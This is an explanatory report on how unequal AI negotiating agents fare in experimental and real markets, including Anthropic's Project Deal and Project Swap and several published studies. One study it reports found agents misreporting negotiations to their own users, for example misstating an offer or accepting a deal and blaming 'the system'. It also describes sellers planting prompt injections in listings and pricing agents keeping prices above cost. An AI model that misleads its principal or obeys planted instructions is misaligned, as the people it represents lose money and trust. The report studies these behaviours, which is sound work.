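Using a stronger model can be cheap. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash with Gemini-2.5-Pro raised a buyer's score from 21.0% to 43.4%. Gemini-2.5-Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $0.30 and $2.50 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. If a model reads 16,000 tokens in each of ten rounds and writes 11,000 in total, the stronger model costs about 23 cents more per negotiation, not counting any extra hidden reasoning. On a lamp with a $20 surplus, the buyer would gain about $4.48. The upgrade would pay for itself on any surplus above about $1.

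Profit checks are even cheaper because they need only a little arithmetic, but the principal has to know its own costs and limits. Training has a large fixed cost. Bergemann and colleagues used a machine with eight high-end graphics processors and also paid for GPT-4.1 as a practice opponent. Training makes little sense for someone selling one lamp, but it could make sense for a firm that negotiates thousands of contracts, especially since the trained buyer from Liu and colleagues earned more than GPT-5.4 and is small enough to run cheaply.

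The stronger side can adopt most of these measures too, and some then cancel out. For example, prompted patience raised the first proposer's share from 59% to 81% in the earlier calculation with Rubinstein's formula. If both agents bargain as though their discount factors were 0.9, that share falls to 53%.

Profit checks should narrow the gap even if every agent uses them. In Liang and Xu's tests, only models below the flagship tier signed loss-making contracts, so a check would have changed nothing for the flagships. *PieArena*'s scaffold also tended to help weaker negotiators more than stronger ones when every model had it.

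Training is more likely to start an arms race. *Learning to Sell* trained a seller against the buyers that Liu and colleagues had trained, which raised the seller's share of the possible profit against them from 18.4% to 42.5%. Neither project trained a frontier model in the same way, so a trained frontier seller might win back everything that a small trained buyer had gained.

The persuasion experiments applied balanced training to both Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, the larger model scored 58.0% overall and the smaller one 43.2%, a difference of about 15 points. Training raised the smaller model's score to 61.0%, slightly above the untrained larger model's, but it also raised the larger model's score to 74.6%, leaving a difference of about 14 points. The smaller model was still much safer than before, because it kept its correct answers more than twice as often when given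 a false argument.

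## Marketplaces where agents traded for real people

In most bargaining experiments, the researchers invent the goods and the price limits, so nobody gets richer or poorer when an agent bargains badly. Anthropic has run two markets in which agents traded things that people owned. The first, Project Deal, also tested whether people with a weaker agent got worse results and whether they could tell.

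### How Project Deal worked

Project Deal ran for a week in December 2025 at Anthropic's San Francisco office. In interviews lasting under ten minutes, Claude asked each of the 69 employees who volunteered what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. Everyone had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

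The agents traded on Slack, a workplace chat platform. They took turns in random order. On each turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents negotiated in ordinary language, with no set procedure. Once trading began, no employee could step in.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and the same belongings:

| Run | Models | Visible to employees | Goods changed hands |
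|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5 only | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | Claude Opus 4.5 only | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's frontier model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. In runs B and C, each employee had an even chance of being assigned either model. Employees answered a survey about the results before learning which run was real and how the runs differed. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total.

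Random assignment makes this the best evidence so far on how much real people lose when their agent is less capable. Employees did not choose their model, so those with Haiku should not differ systematically from those with Opus, and many employees had one model in run B and the other in run C. Both models come from the same company, which limits the effect of provider profiles. However, every participant was a volunteer who worked for that company, and there was no run in which everyone had Haiku.

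### More deals

Anthropic estimates that employees completed 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku. If the choice of model had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.1% of the time (p = 0.001). The estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 3.3 deals. The estimate uses only runs B and C and includes a separate baseline for each person, so it does not depend on who had the most attractive belongings. Adding a baseline for each run raises the estimate only slightly, to 2.11.

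Two deals is a lot in a market this size. The agents completed 782 deals over the four runs, so the average person took part in about 5.7 per run, counting both purchases and sales.

Most of the extra deals were probably purchases. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell when Opus offered it (p = 0.057, interval roughly zero to 13.5 points). Employees had about eight items each for sale, so that is about half an extra sale per employee. If the 2.07 extra deals include both sales and purchases, about 1.5 of them would be purchases.

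A higher number of deals does not always mean more surplus. In the real run, for example, an Opus agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

The estimate also does not show that there would be more deals overall if everyone switched to Opus. Each item could sell only once per run, so if an Opus agent bought a bike that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought a few turns later, the gap between the two users widened by two deals but the total number of deals stayed the same.

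### Better prices

Anthropic first compared prices for 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through Opus and once through Haiku. Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). Anthropic describes two examples, both with price gaps more than seven times that average. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold it for $35, because Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 from Opus and $38 from Haiku.

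The paired comparison ignores the buyer's model, so Anthropic also fitted a regression to all 782 deals:

price = item baseline + run baseline + seller effect (if Opus sells) + buyer effect (if Opus buys) + chance

The item baseline prevents expensive goods from distorting the result, even though one model might have had more of them to sell. Suppose Opus buyers pay $52 for a painting when an Opus agent sells it in one run and $50 when a Haiku agent sells it in the other. They also pay $14 for a plant sold by Opus and $11 for the same plant sold by Haiku. The regression uses the differences of $2 and $3.

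An item that sold only once cannot contribute to the estimate, because its baseline can be set to match its price exactly. The result comes from the 161 items that sold at least twice. Runs A and D had no Haiku agents, so they cannot show the effect of the model directly, but they improve the estimate of each item's usual price.

Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item (p = 0.030), and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less (p = 0.015). The implied 95% intervals are about $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers, so the direction of both effects is fairly clear, but either could be trivial or about twice as large as estimated.

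The estimates are 13% of the mean price of $20.05 for sellers and 12% for buyers. The effect on surplus share was probably larger. If a $20 item had a surplus of $10, $2.68 would be 27% of that surplus. The choice of seller and the choice of buyer mattered about equally here, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' haggling experiments the choice of seller mattered much more.

The average person made about 2.8 sales and 2.8 purchases over a whole run. Based on the estimated effects, being represented by Haiku instead of Opus in all of them would cost that person about $14.50, plus anything lost by missing deals.

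Because the regression adds the two effects together, it also implies a price for each pairing of models:

| Seller | Buyer | Price compared with an Opus–Opus deal |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | $2.45 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.68 lower |
| Haiku | Haiku | $0.23 lower |

If the effects of the buyer's and seller's models on price add together, two people who both had Haiku would trade at almost the same price as two people who both had Opus. The weaker model would then get its user worse prices mainly because other people have a stronger one. Only a market run entirely on Haiku could properly test whether the effects add together.

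### Why the largest price gap is misleading

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the regression's estimate of $2.45 for the effect of the buyer's model.

These are averages over the goods that sold in each kind of pairing, so they mix the effect of the model with differences between the goods. If Haiku buyers bought more bikes and fewer paperbacks, their average price would be higher even if they bargained perfectly. Such averages can differ even when the models are the same. All 186 deals in the real run were between Opus agents, and their average price was about $21.50, nearly $3 above the $18.63 average for Opus–Opus deals.

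Opus sellers may also have had an advantage over Haiku buyers beyond the separate effects of the seller's model and the buyer's model. The regression has no term for such an advantage, and the raw averages can't separate it from differences in the goods traded.

Anthropic acknowledges that even the regression has a weakness. The company assigned the models at random, but not the deals. An Opus seller may have been better at finding keen buyers, as with the ruby. That would help its user, but the $2.68 may then overstate how much more Opus would get from the same buyer.

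The bias could also run the other way. If Haiku sold difficult items only when an unusually keen buyer came along, its completed sales would overstate how well it did across all its attempts. The estimate of 2.07 extra deals avoids this problem because it covers everyone, including people whose agents closed few deals.

### Whether people noticed

After trading ended, Anthropic showed employees their results from all four runs and surveyed them about the results. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. The participants did not know which model had represented them in each run.

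Employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Employees' satisfaction with individual deals, also on a seven-point scale, was 0.22 points higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.378). Employees also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher (p = 0.345).

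Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, and at one point calls the inequality "imperceptible". The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* goes further, saying these people "had no idea". But the survey was small, and its failure to detect a difference is not evidence that people cannot tell when they have the weaker model.

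The ranking test could easily have missed a real preference. With 28 people, the result is statistically significant only if at least 20 choose the same model. If 70% of all users would prefer their Opus run, a sample of 28 would reach 20 only about half the time. In the study, 17 people preferred their Opus run, which is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. The satisfaction result is compatible with anything from a slight advantage for Haiku to a 0.7-point advantage for Opus.

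The fairness scores are almost identical, but whether that makes them more conclusive depends on how employees used the scale. Suppose 1 means unfair to the buyer and 7 means unfair to the seller. Haiku users tended to pay too much as buyers, which should lower their scores, and to charge too little as sellers, which should raise them. Anthropic averaged purchases and sales together, so the two effects would cancel out and leave a score near 4. They would not cancel out if 1 meant unfair to oneself and 7 meant unfair to the other person.

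The 11 people who preferred their Haiku run were not necessarily mistaken either. Haiku users did worse on average, but an employee might have found a bike they really wanted in the Haiku run and nothing of interest in the Opus run. Getting the right item could easily matter more than a price difference of about $14.50. To find out whether people notice a bad result, Anthropic would have to compare each person's ranking with what they gained in each run, not just with which model represented them. It could also ask people to guess which run used the weaker model and pay them for correct guesses.

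People would probably still often fail to notice that their agent was weak. The owner of the folding bike would ordinarily see a sale at $38 and never learn that another agent could have got $65. Employees in the survey had four sets of results to compare, which ordinary customers do not have, but they still showed no clear preference for the stronger model. General satisfaction would not reveal a weak agent either. Most volunteers said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for an agent like this, though they did not know which model had served them in which run.

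### Instructions, and differences between principals

Anthropic also compared the effect of the model with the effect of the instructions. Some employees wanted a friendly agent, including one who did not want colleagues to think of him as a haggler. Others wanted an aggressive agent that would open with very low offers. Claude read the interviews and classified each person's instructions as aggressive or not.

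| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95 (p = 0.275) |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than aggressive instructions. The price estimates point that way, but the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, because one effect can be statistically significant and another not without the first being larger. For buyers, the data are compatible with aggressive instructions saving as much as $3.30 per item, more than the estimated effect of the model. The estimated effects of the model and the instructions on the chance of a sale are close together.

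The employees also chose their own instructions, so those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed in other ways. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was the $0.95 in the table. The adjustment is right if these employees owned more expensive things, but if they asked more for similar things, the higher sale prices were partly a result of asking for more, and the adjustment removes some of the effect Anthropic wanted to measure.

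Anthropic notes some tension between its result and that of Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. On that evidence, differences between people would still affect their deals even if everyone used the same model.

Both findings could be right. Anthropic's employees probably differ much less in their skill with Claude than the general public does, so skill would explain less of the difference in their results. People can also ask an agent for things other than aggression, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' prompt-writing competition, warmth and written reasoning were associated with better results.

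The instructions had limited effect even though the agents followed them. It is evidently easier to change how an agent talks than to change the price it gets. One employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout, even pretending to wipe away a tear while it haggled over the folding bike.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's second market, Project Swap, which it described in September 2026, tested more directly how well an agent knows what its principal wants. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes, then sent an agent onto an open trading floor to pitch, haggle and make deals. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

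Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's ranking of the same books. On average, the two agreed on the order of 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though it is only about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect match.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their participants. For example, if a reader would most enjoy a detective novel but her agent concludes from the chat that she wants a history of Rome, better negotiating skills would make the agent more likely to get her the history without correcting its mistake. The stronger model made the same kind of mistake in Project Deal when it bought a duplicate snowboard.

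Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This was a better test than Project Deal because the experimenters chose the instructions and the repetition reduced the influence of luck. The model again affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Missing information caused most of the market's shortfall, but a weak model may still matter to its user. The shortfall concerns the total benefit to everyone, while a capability gap can also affect who gets what. If two people want the same novel equally, the one with the stronger agent may get it more often. The total benefit would be the same whoever got the novel, but the person with the weaker agent would more often end up with a book they wanted less. A longer interview could help an agent pursue the right book, but it would not make the agent better at getting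 that book when someone else wants it too.

### Principals who stay involved

In both of Anthropic's markets, the agents traded without consulting anyone. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, an October 2026 study by researchers at New York University and Stanford, tested how negotiations change when the user remains available. It covers 11,200 self-play negotiations across eight models and seven games. GPT-5.6-Terra played the user on one side, so the results may not carry over exactly to human users.

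The agent's prompt fully described the user's preferences when no user took part. When a user did take part, the agent had to ask about those preferences. It could also consult the user during the negotiation, and it needed the user's consent to close a deal. The user could not see what the two agents said to each other.

The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Most of the benefit came in games about dividing a single amount, with gains of 35.8% in a simple sale and 25.9% in a game about splitting $100. Two games in which both sides could gain by trading different items showed no significant change. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9 and conceded in smaller steps.

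The gain disappeared when the user gave only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". When the user participated fully in the opening consultation but gave stock replies afterwards, the gain was 7.0%, about half of the total. People in Project Deal also contributed only before trading began, so they may have missed the additional gain from answering an agent's questions during the negotiation.

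User involvement could help people with weaker agents more. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 19.0% more with a user present, while the newer and larger Claude Sonnet 5 earned only 1.7% more, a gain that was not statistically significant. But self-play cannot show whether an attentive user with Haiku would do as well as an absent user with a stronger model.

Agents with a user were also more likely to present a flexible preference as a fixed limit, doing so in 17.4% of negotiations compared with 2.9% for agents without one. One user described a figure as a target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Presenting preferences this way had almost no relationship with the payout in these games, although Schelling's theory suggests that such a commitment could improve a deal if the other side believes it.

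More seriously, agents misinformed the people they represented. In 13.0% of negotiations with a user, a judge model found that the agent gave the user an account that conflicted with the real conversation or left out an important alternative. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another told its user it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the other side's proposal and blamed "the system".

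Claude Haiku 4.5 misreported to the user in 46.0% of negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 15.1% and GPT-5.6-Terra in 1.3%. But Qwen3.8-Flash misreported less often than Qwen3.7-Plus (4.9% compared with 14.9%), so honesty towards the user seems to depend on more than a model's tier.

Misreporting had essentially no correlation with payouts, so a good result did not indicate an honest agent. The employees in Project Deal at least judged their agents from the actual record of purchases and sales. A principal who hears about a negotiation only from the agent has less evidence, and with Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, the agent's account would have been unreliable nearly half the time.

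## Simulated markets, deployed negotiators and the dispute over inequality

Competition might protect people with weak agents, because a buyer whose agent gets a bad offer from one seller can often try another. But the agent has to find the other sellers, compare their offers and recognise false claims, and a weak agent may do those things badly too.

### Choosing among many sellers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Microsoft, simulated a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched the listings, wrote to the businesses' agents and paid for one of the orders they proposed.

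A purchase is worth nothing to the customer unless it includes everything they requested, in which case it is worth twice the average price of the items. Suppose that average is $20 and the customer wants outdoor seating. An $18 order from a restaurant that has it leaves the customer $22 better off ($40 − $18), while the same order from a restaurant without it leaves them $18 worse off. Choosing the wrong business therefore costs the customer much more than missing a small discount.

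GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible result when a perfect search tool gave them the three best matches. With ordinary keyword search, the leading companies' models still did better than a buyer who ignored businesses' features and picked the cheapest one with the right items. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were competitive when they received the best matches but fell behind when they had to search, so a better search tool narrowed their gap with the leading companies' models. Size was a poor guide to performance, as Qwen3-14B did worse than the smaller but newer Qwen3-4B, sometimes stopping before it had paid and sometimes buying indiscriminately.

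As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted every business it saw but did not make better purchases.

Every model also favoured the first offer it received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but even at its best it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. This bias does no harm if the offers are equally good. If a later offer is better, the customer misses it, and businesses gain more by answering quickly than by cutting prices. Competition gives little protection to a buyer whose agent doesn't compare offers, and using a more capable model did not reliably solve the problem.

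The models differed much more in how well they resisted manipulation. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake awards, invented customer reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others contained prompt injections, such as a fake system instruction to choose that business regardless of other factors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash resisted most of them, although a strongly worded injection had some effect on Gemini. Injections often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the dishonest business.

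In this respect a capability gap persisted despite competition, as the weaker agents did not buy from the honest rivals available to them. GPT-4o was an older flagship model, so differences in age and safety training may explain part of the result.

### Auctions in which traders know each other's limits

Markets of language models can also work badly when all the agents are equally strong. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic auction experiments with language models in place of people. Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than in human markets, or not at all, and the markets realised less of the available gains from trade. Behaviour varied by model family and role, much as it does in one-to-one bargaining.

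In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) examined how information affects such markets. In their auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time. A program matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, until a bid is below the asking price it was matched with. With "coarse" information, agents know their own limit and how the buyers and sellers rank. With full information, they also know everyone's exact limits.

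Full information reduced the total gain for nine of the ten models tested, each of which traded with copies of itself:

| Model | Gain realised, coarse information | Gain realised, full information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but their bids and asks no longer overlapped. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $70 for something that costs the seller $30. If they know only the rankings, the buyer might cautiously bid $60 and the seller ask $40, and they trade at $50. If both know there is $40 to divide, the buyer might bid $40 and the seller ask $60, so they miss a trade that would have benefited both.

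Neither side captured the missing gains, because a failed trade benefits neither. But in a smaller test with four models, the sellers' share of the gains rose when only they knew the other side's exact limits, and fell when only the buyers did. Each side therefore has a reason to seek the other's limits, although both may lose if both succeed.

Barter produced clearer winners. Erdogan and colleagues also had pairs of agents exchange goods, sometimes in markets where one agent could gain more than the other from a lopsided trade. With GPT-6 Sol, when the agent with that advantage moved second, full information raised its gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and lowered its partner's by 22.5%. Both agents ran on the same model, so the winner's advantage came from its position, not from greater ability.

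Using a stronger model did not prevent the losses in the auction. With full information, Claude Opus 5.5 realised much less of the gain than Claude Sonnet 5, a lower-tier model. Total gains also fell in all six combinations in which one model ran the buyers and another the sellers.

### Competition between pricing agents

Comparing sellers helps a buyer little if they all charge high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two sellers of identical goods who set prices repeatedly, with every customer buying from the cheaper one. If each item costs the sellers $5 and one charges $10, the other can win every sale by charging slightly less. Both have a reason to keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $5.

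Ordinary learning programs usually settled near cost, as 25 of 28 pairings had after ten million periods. With language models, the result depended on how they were deployed. In one set-up, the agent saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period. Two such agents could keep prices high. In another, the agent received a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, assigned probabilities to a list of possible prices, which software then used to draw prices. Two of these agents moved towards cost.

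Prices could also stay high when different kinds of agents competed. In one case, an agent with the full price history faced an agent that worked from summaries and could not see its rival's prices. The first agent set a high price, and the second learned to charge slightly less. The first occasionally cut its price for a short time to win sales. Both agents could keep their prices above cost this way, at their customers' expense.

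In this market, language models earned higher profits against ordinary learning programs because they adapted faster. Programs that learn only from their own sales can need between 100,000 and ten million periods to settle, and a language model can profitably undercut them in the meantime. This advantage largely disappeared against simple programs that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned.

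### Agents that hire each other

Trade can also help weaker participants by letting them specialise. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) created a market in which 25 agents hired one another for work such as coding, data analysis and document editing. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, each ran five agents with different skills. All 25 started with the same amount of money.

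An agent posts the tasks it receives from its principal, and the others bid for them. The winner does the work and is guaranteed half its bid. The agent that posted the task then inspects the work and decides how much of the other half to pay. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

After 24 rounds, the Gini coefficient for wealth was 0.33 in the market, compared with 0.42 when each agent did its own tasks. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has equal wealth and approaches 1 when one participant has everything. The market also produced 1.58 times as much surplus per completed task. An agent that was good at coding but bad at editing could pay another agent to edit, which plausibly explains both results.

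The lower inequality is encouraging, but it does not show that trade protects people from much stronger agents. The Gini coefficient covers all 25 agents together, so it does not show how those on the weakest model fared. The agents on each model also had the same mix of skills, so no model's agents lacked a speciality to sell. Removing the poorest agents could by itself reduce measured inequality. Agents also paid less than the agreed price for 14% of adequate work. An agent that cannot judge quality may underpay its contractor without meaning to.

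### Negotiators already in use

Companies already use software to negotiate, usually with people. Walmart has used a chatbot made by Pactum to negotiate with smaller suppliers. A 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article, co-written by a Walmart executive, reported that the chatbot reached agreement with 68% of the suppliers it approached. That rate does not show how Walmart and its suppliers divided the gain, and the account came from the buyer's side. The system also predates today's language model agents, so it provides little evidence about gaps between them.

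Consumer agents have also mostly worked in transactions where only one side has an agent. In October 2025, Bansal and colleagues described OpenAI's Operator, which browses websites for a shopper, and Amazon's Rufus and Expedia's Romie, which answer customers' questions for a business. The designers of each assumed that the other side had no agent.

Companies have since been building systems to connect the two sides. Google developed a payment protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, that uses signed digital mandates to authorise an agent's purchases. Bichler and colleagues report that by 2026 software vendors were offering designs for merchant agents that can prepare price changes for a human operator to approve. These products make trade between agents easier, but they are not evidence of who gets the better deal.

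The most detailed results from real trades with agents on both sides come from Project Deal and Project Swap. Anthropic published both and sells the models it compared. For a firm or household choosing an agent in late 2026, most of the relevant evidence still comes from simulations.

### Whether unequal agents will widen inequality

Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to agents, in number as well as quality, could deepen existing inequality. A large firm can run many agents in parallel and so search more widely than a person with one. It can also use its customers' data to improve its agents, which can then attract more customers and bring in more data. People with fewer alternatives may rely more heavily on their agents, so a bad agent or an interruption in service would hurt them more.

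Several experiments support part of this argument. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices. In *Market-Bench* (2026), where 20 agents bought stock and competed to resell it, a small group kept increasing its capital while most of the others struggled to break even.

Small advantages can become large when traders reinvest what they earn. If two traders start with the same capital and one earns 1% a month while the other breaks even, the first will have 82% more after five years. By contrast, a household that overpays by 1% on $20,000 of annual purchases loses $200 a year, and the loss compounds only if the household would have saved or invested the money. Compounding therefore matters more to firms and investors than to shoppers. *Market-Bench* ran for only six time steps with simulated customers, so it cannot show how long the leaders would have stayed ahead.

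Sharp and colleagues do not treat greater inequality as inevitable. If the benefits of extra capability diminish, a cheap agent may be good enough for most purposes. Running more copies of the same agent can also bring returns that fall quickly, because the copies' work overlaps.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *The Coasean Singularity?*. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements shape how people organise business. Agents could greatly reduce these costs. Because software costs almost nothing to copy, good agents should also be less scarce than good human negotiators, and their providers should have less power to charge high prices.

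This could matter most to people who now have no representative, such as someone who buys a home once a decade from a seller whose estate agent negotiates every day. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could draw on experience from millions of transactions and give that buyer the bargaining power of a frequent trader. Suppose a tenant would pay $1,500 a month in rent without help, $1,450 with a cheap AI agent and $1,430 with an expensive one. A tenant with the cheap agent would pay $20 a month more than a richer tenant with the expensive one, but $50 less than with no agent.

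The best evidence for this view comes from people using AI in other markets. Shahidi and colleagues cite one study in which job seekers had better outcomes when an AI, rather than a person, interviewed them, and another in which help with writing applications increased hiring. Neither study involved two agents bargaining. If landlords also adopted agents, the tenant's $50 gain might shrink or disappear.

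Cheap agents may also create new problems. If every applicant can send hundreds of tailored job applications, employers will find it harder to identify the best candidates. If an agent performs better with more computing power, its price may rise when more is at stake, which would again favour people who can pay. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare an open question.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also expect agents to lower the cost of searching and trading, which could strengthen competition between sellers. But they warn that bargaining between agents could destroy surplus. Principals can choose their agents' preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's, so each might select an agent that cares little about reaching agreement, and the two agents would then hold out. Erdogan and colleagues' auctions show a similar loss, although the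 cause there was information.

Bargaining may matter less than both arguments imply. Many shops charge everyone the same posted price, so a poor negotiator pays no more than a good one. A buyer can also switch to another company's agent, and differences in how companies' models bargain can matter as much as the difference between a flagship model and a cheaper one. On this view, competition and a free choice of agent would help consumers more than equal bargaining skill would.

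Posted prices remove a stronger agent's advantage in bargaining over price, but not its other advantages. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the weaker agents' main problems were searching badly and trusting dishonest sellers, which fixed prices would not solve. Sellers may also stop charging everyone the same price. When agents reveal detailed information about their users, firms can set a personal price for each customer, which may suit some customers better but may also exploit those least likely to walk away.

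Competition does not guarantee low prices either. In work by Bichler and colleagues, sellers could keep prices above cost without any agreement between their owners. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of a similar problem in Germany's retail petrol market after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. The internet also did not eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists had expected it to. If agents make comparison easier, sellers may respond by making their prices harder to compare.

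*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that weaker agents suffer predictable losses but asks whether this inequality would be worse than today's. Online platforms already have great power over their users, and an agent that works for the user could reduce it if platforms give that agent access. Shahidi and colleagues describe platforms that use lawsuits, technical rules and stricter terms of service to keep outside agents away. If a platform admits only its own agent, the user cannot choose a better one.

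### Proposed remedies

#### Disclosing the model

Users usually can't tell how good an agent is or whose interests it serves. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* gives the example of a tool that finds a satisfactory price, but the user can't tell whether it found the best offer or has a reason to promote sponsored products. Providers could be required to disclose which model the agent uses, any payments from sellers and the agent's results on standard tests.

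The case for telling the other side which model an agent uses is much weaker than the case for telling the agent's own principal. When Liu, Shang and Jin let agents see each other's model family, the agents traded much less with other families, and neither the quality of work nor wealth improved. Disclosure could also let a seller recognize a buyer's agent that concedes quickly and open with a higher price.

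#### Duties of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would require an agent's provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own. It would matter most for agents supplied by a marketplace, because these agents may steer users towards products that make the marketplace more money. It could also require honest reports to the user, since some agents misdescribe their negotiations. But it would not make a weak agent negotiate better, so even a perfectly loyal agent could still pay too much.

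Someone must also be responsible when an agent breaks the duty. Hadfield and Koh suggest registering each agent to an identified person or company. But the law usually limits liability for actions that nobody could have foreseen or controlled, and a user who tells an agent to "find me a better phone contract" may have little idea what it will do.

The European Union's new product liability directive extends liability to software and its updates. Shahidi and colleagues call it the most advanced attempt so far to deal with these questions. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data but excludes purely financial loss, so someone whose only loss was a bad price negotiated by their agent would have to rely on other law.

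#### A minimum quality of agent

Governments could provide a public agent or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones. The concept draws on the philosopher John Rawls's account of the basic goods a just society should secure for its citizens. They also warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and make it hard for users to leave.

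The experiments suggest that a minimum standard might require agents to avoid contracts that leave their users worse off, ignore instructions planted in a seller's description and compare more than one offer. Liang and Xu found that capability mainly affected how much value agents created and how reliably they avoided bad contracts, so such a standard could bring substantial benefits. It would not make users' shares of the surplus equal, because wealthier users could still buy better agents.

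A related proposal would let agents deal only with others of similar capability. This might work for two people trading used furniture. It would be less useful to a customer negotiating with an insurer that has a stronger agent, since the customer would have to go without the insurance to avoid that agent.

#### Neutral intermediaries

Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator in their barter markets. A third copy of the model proposed the exchange it estimated would produce the greatest total gain, and the trade went ahead only if both agents privately accepted. All four models tested came close to the maximum gain when the mediator had both sides' exact values, but direct negotiation worked better when the mediator had less information.

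Using a mediator avoids some of the damage from full disclosure, because the agents don't need to see each other's values. But the experimenters gave the mediator the true values. In a real market, each side might lie to get a better proposal, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that no procedure can always remove that problem without outside money. A mediator that maximises the total gain may also recommend a very uneven split. If a marketplace supplies the mediator, users need some assurance that it is neutral.

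#### Audits and licences

Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need something like an occupational licence before they can work in fields such as law or finance. Deciding what to test would be difficult. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that an auditor would need to inspect the model and its prompt, and also know which prices the agent can see, what it remembers, how often it acts and whom it competes against. Two sellers' agents might each pass a test alone but still keep prices high when they compete with each other.

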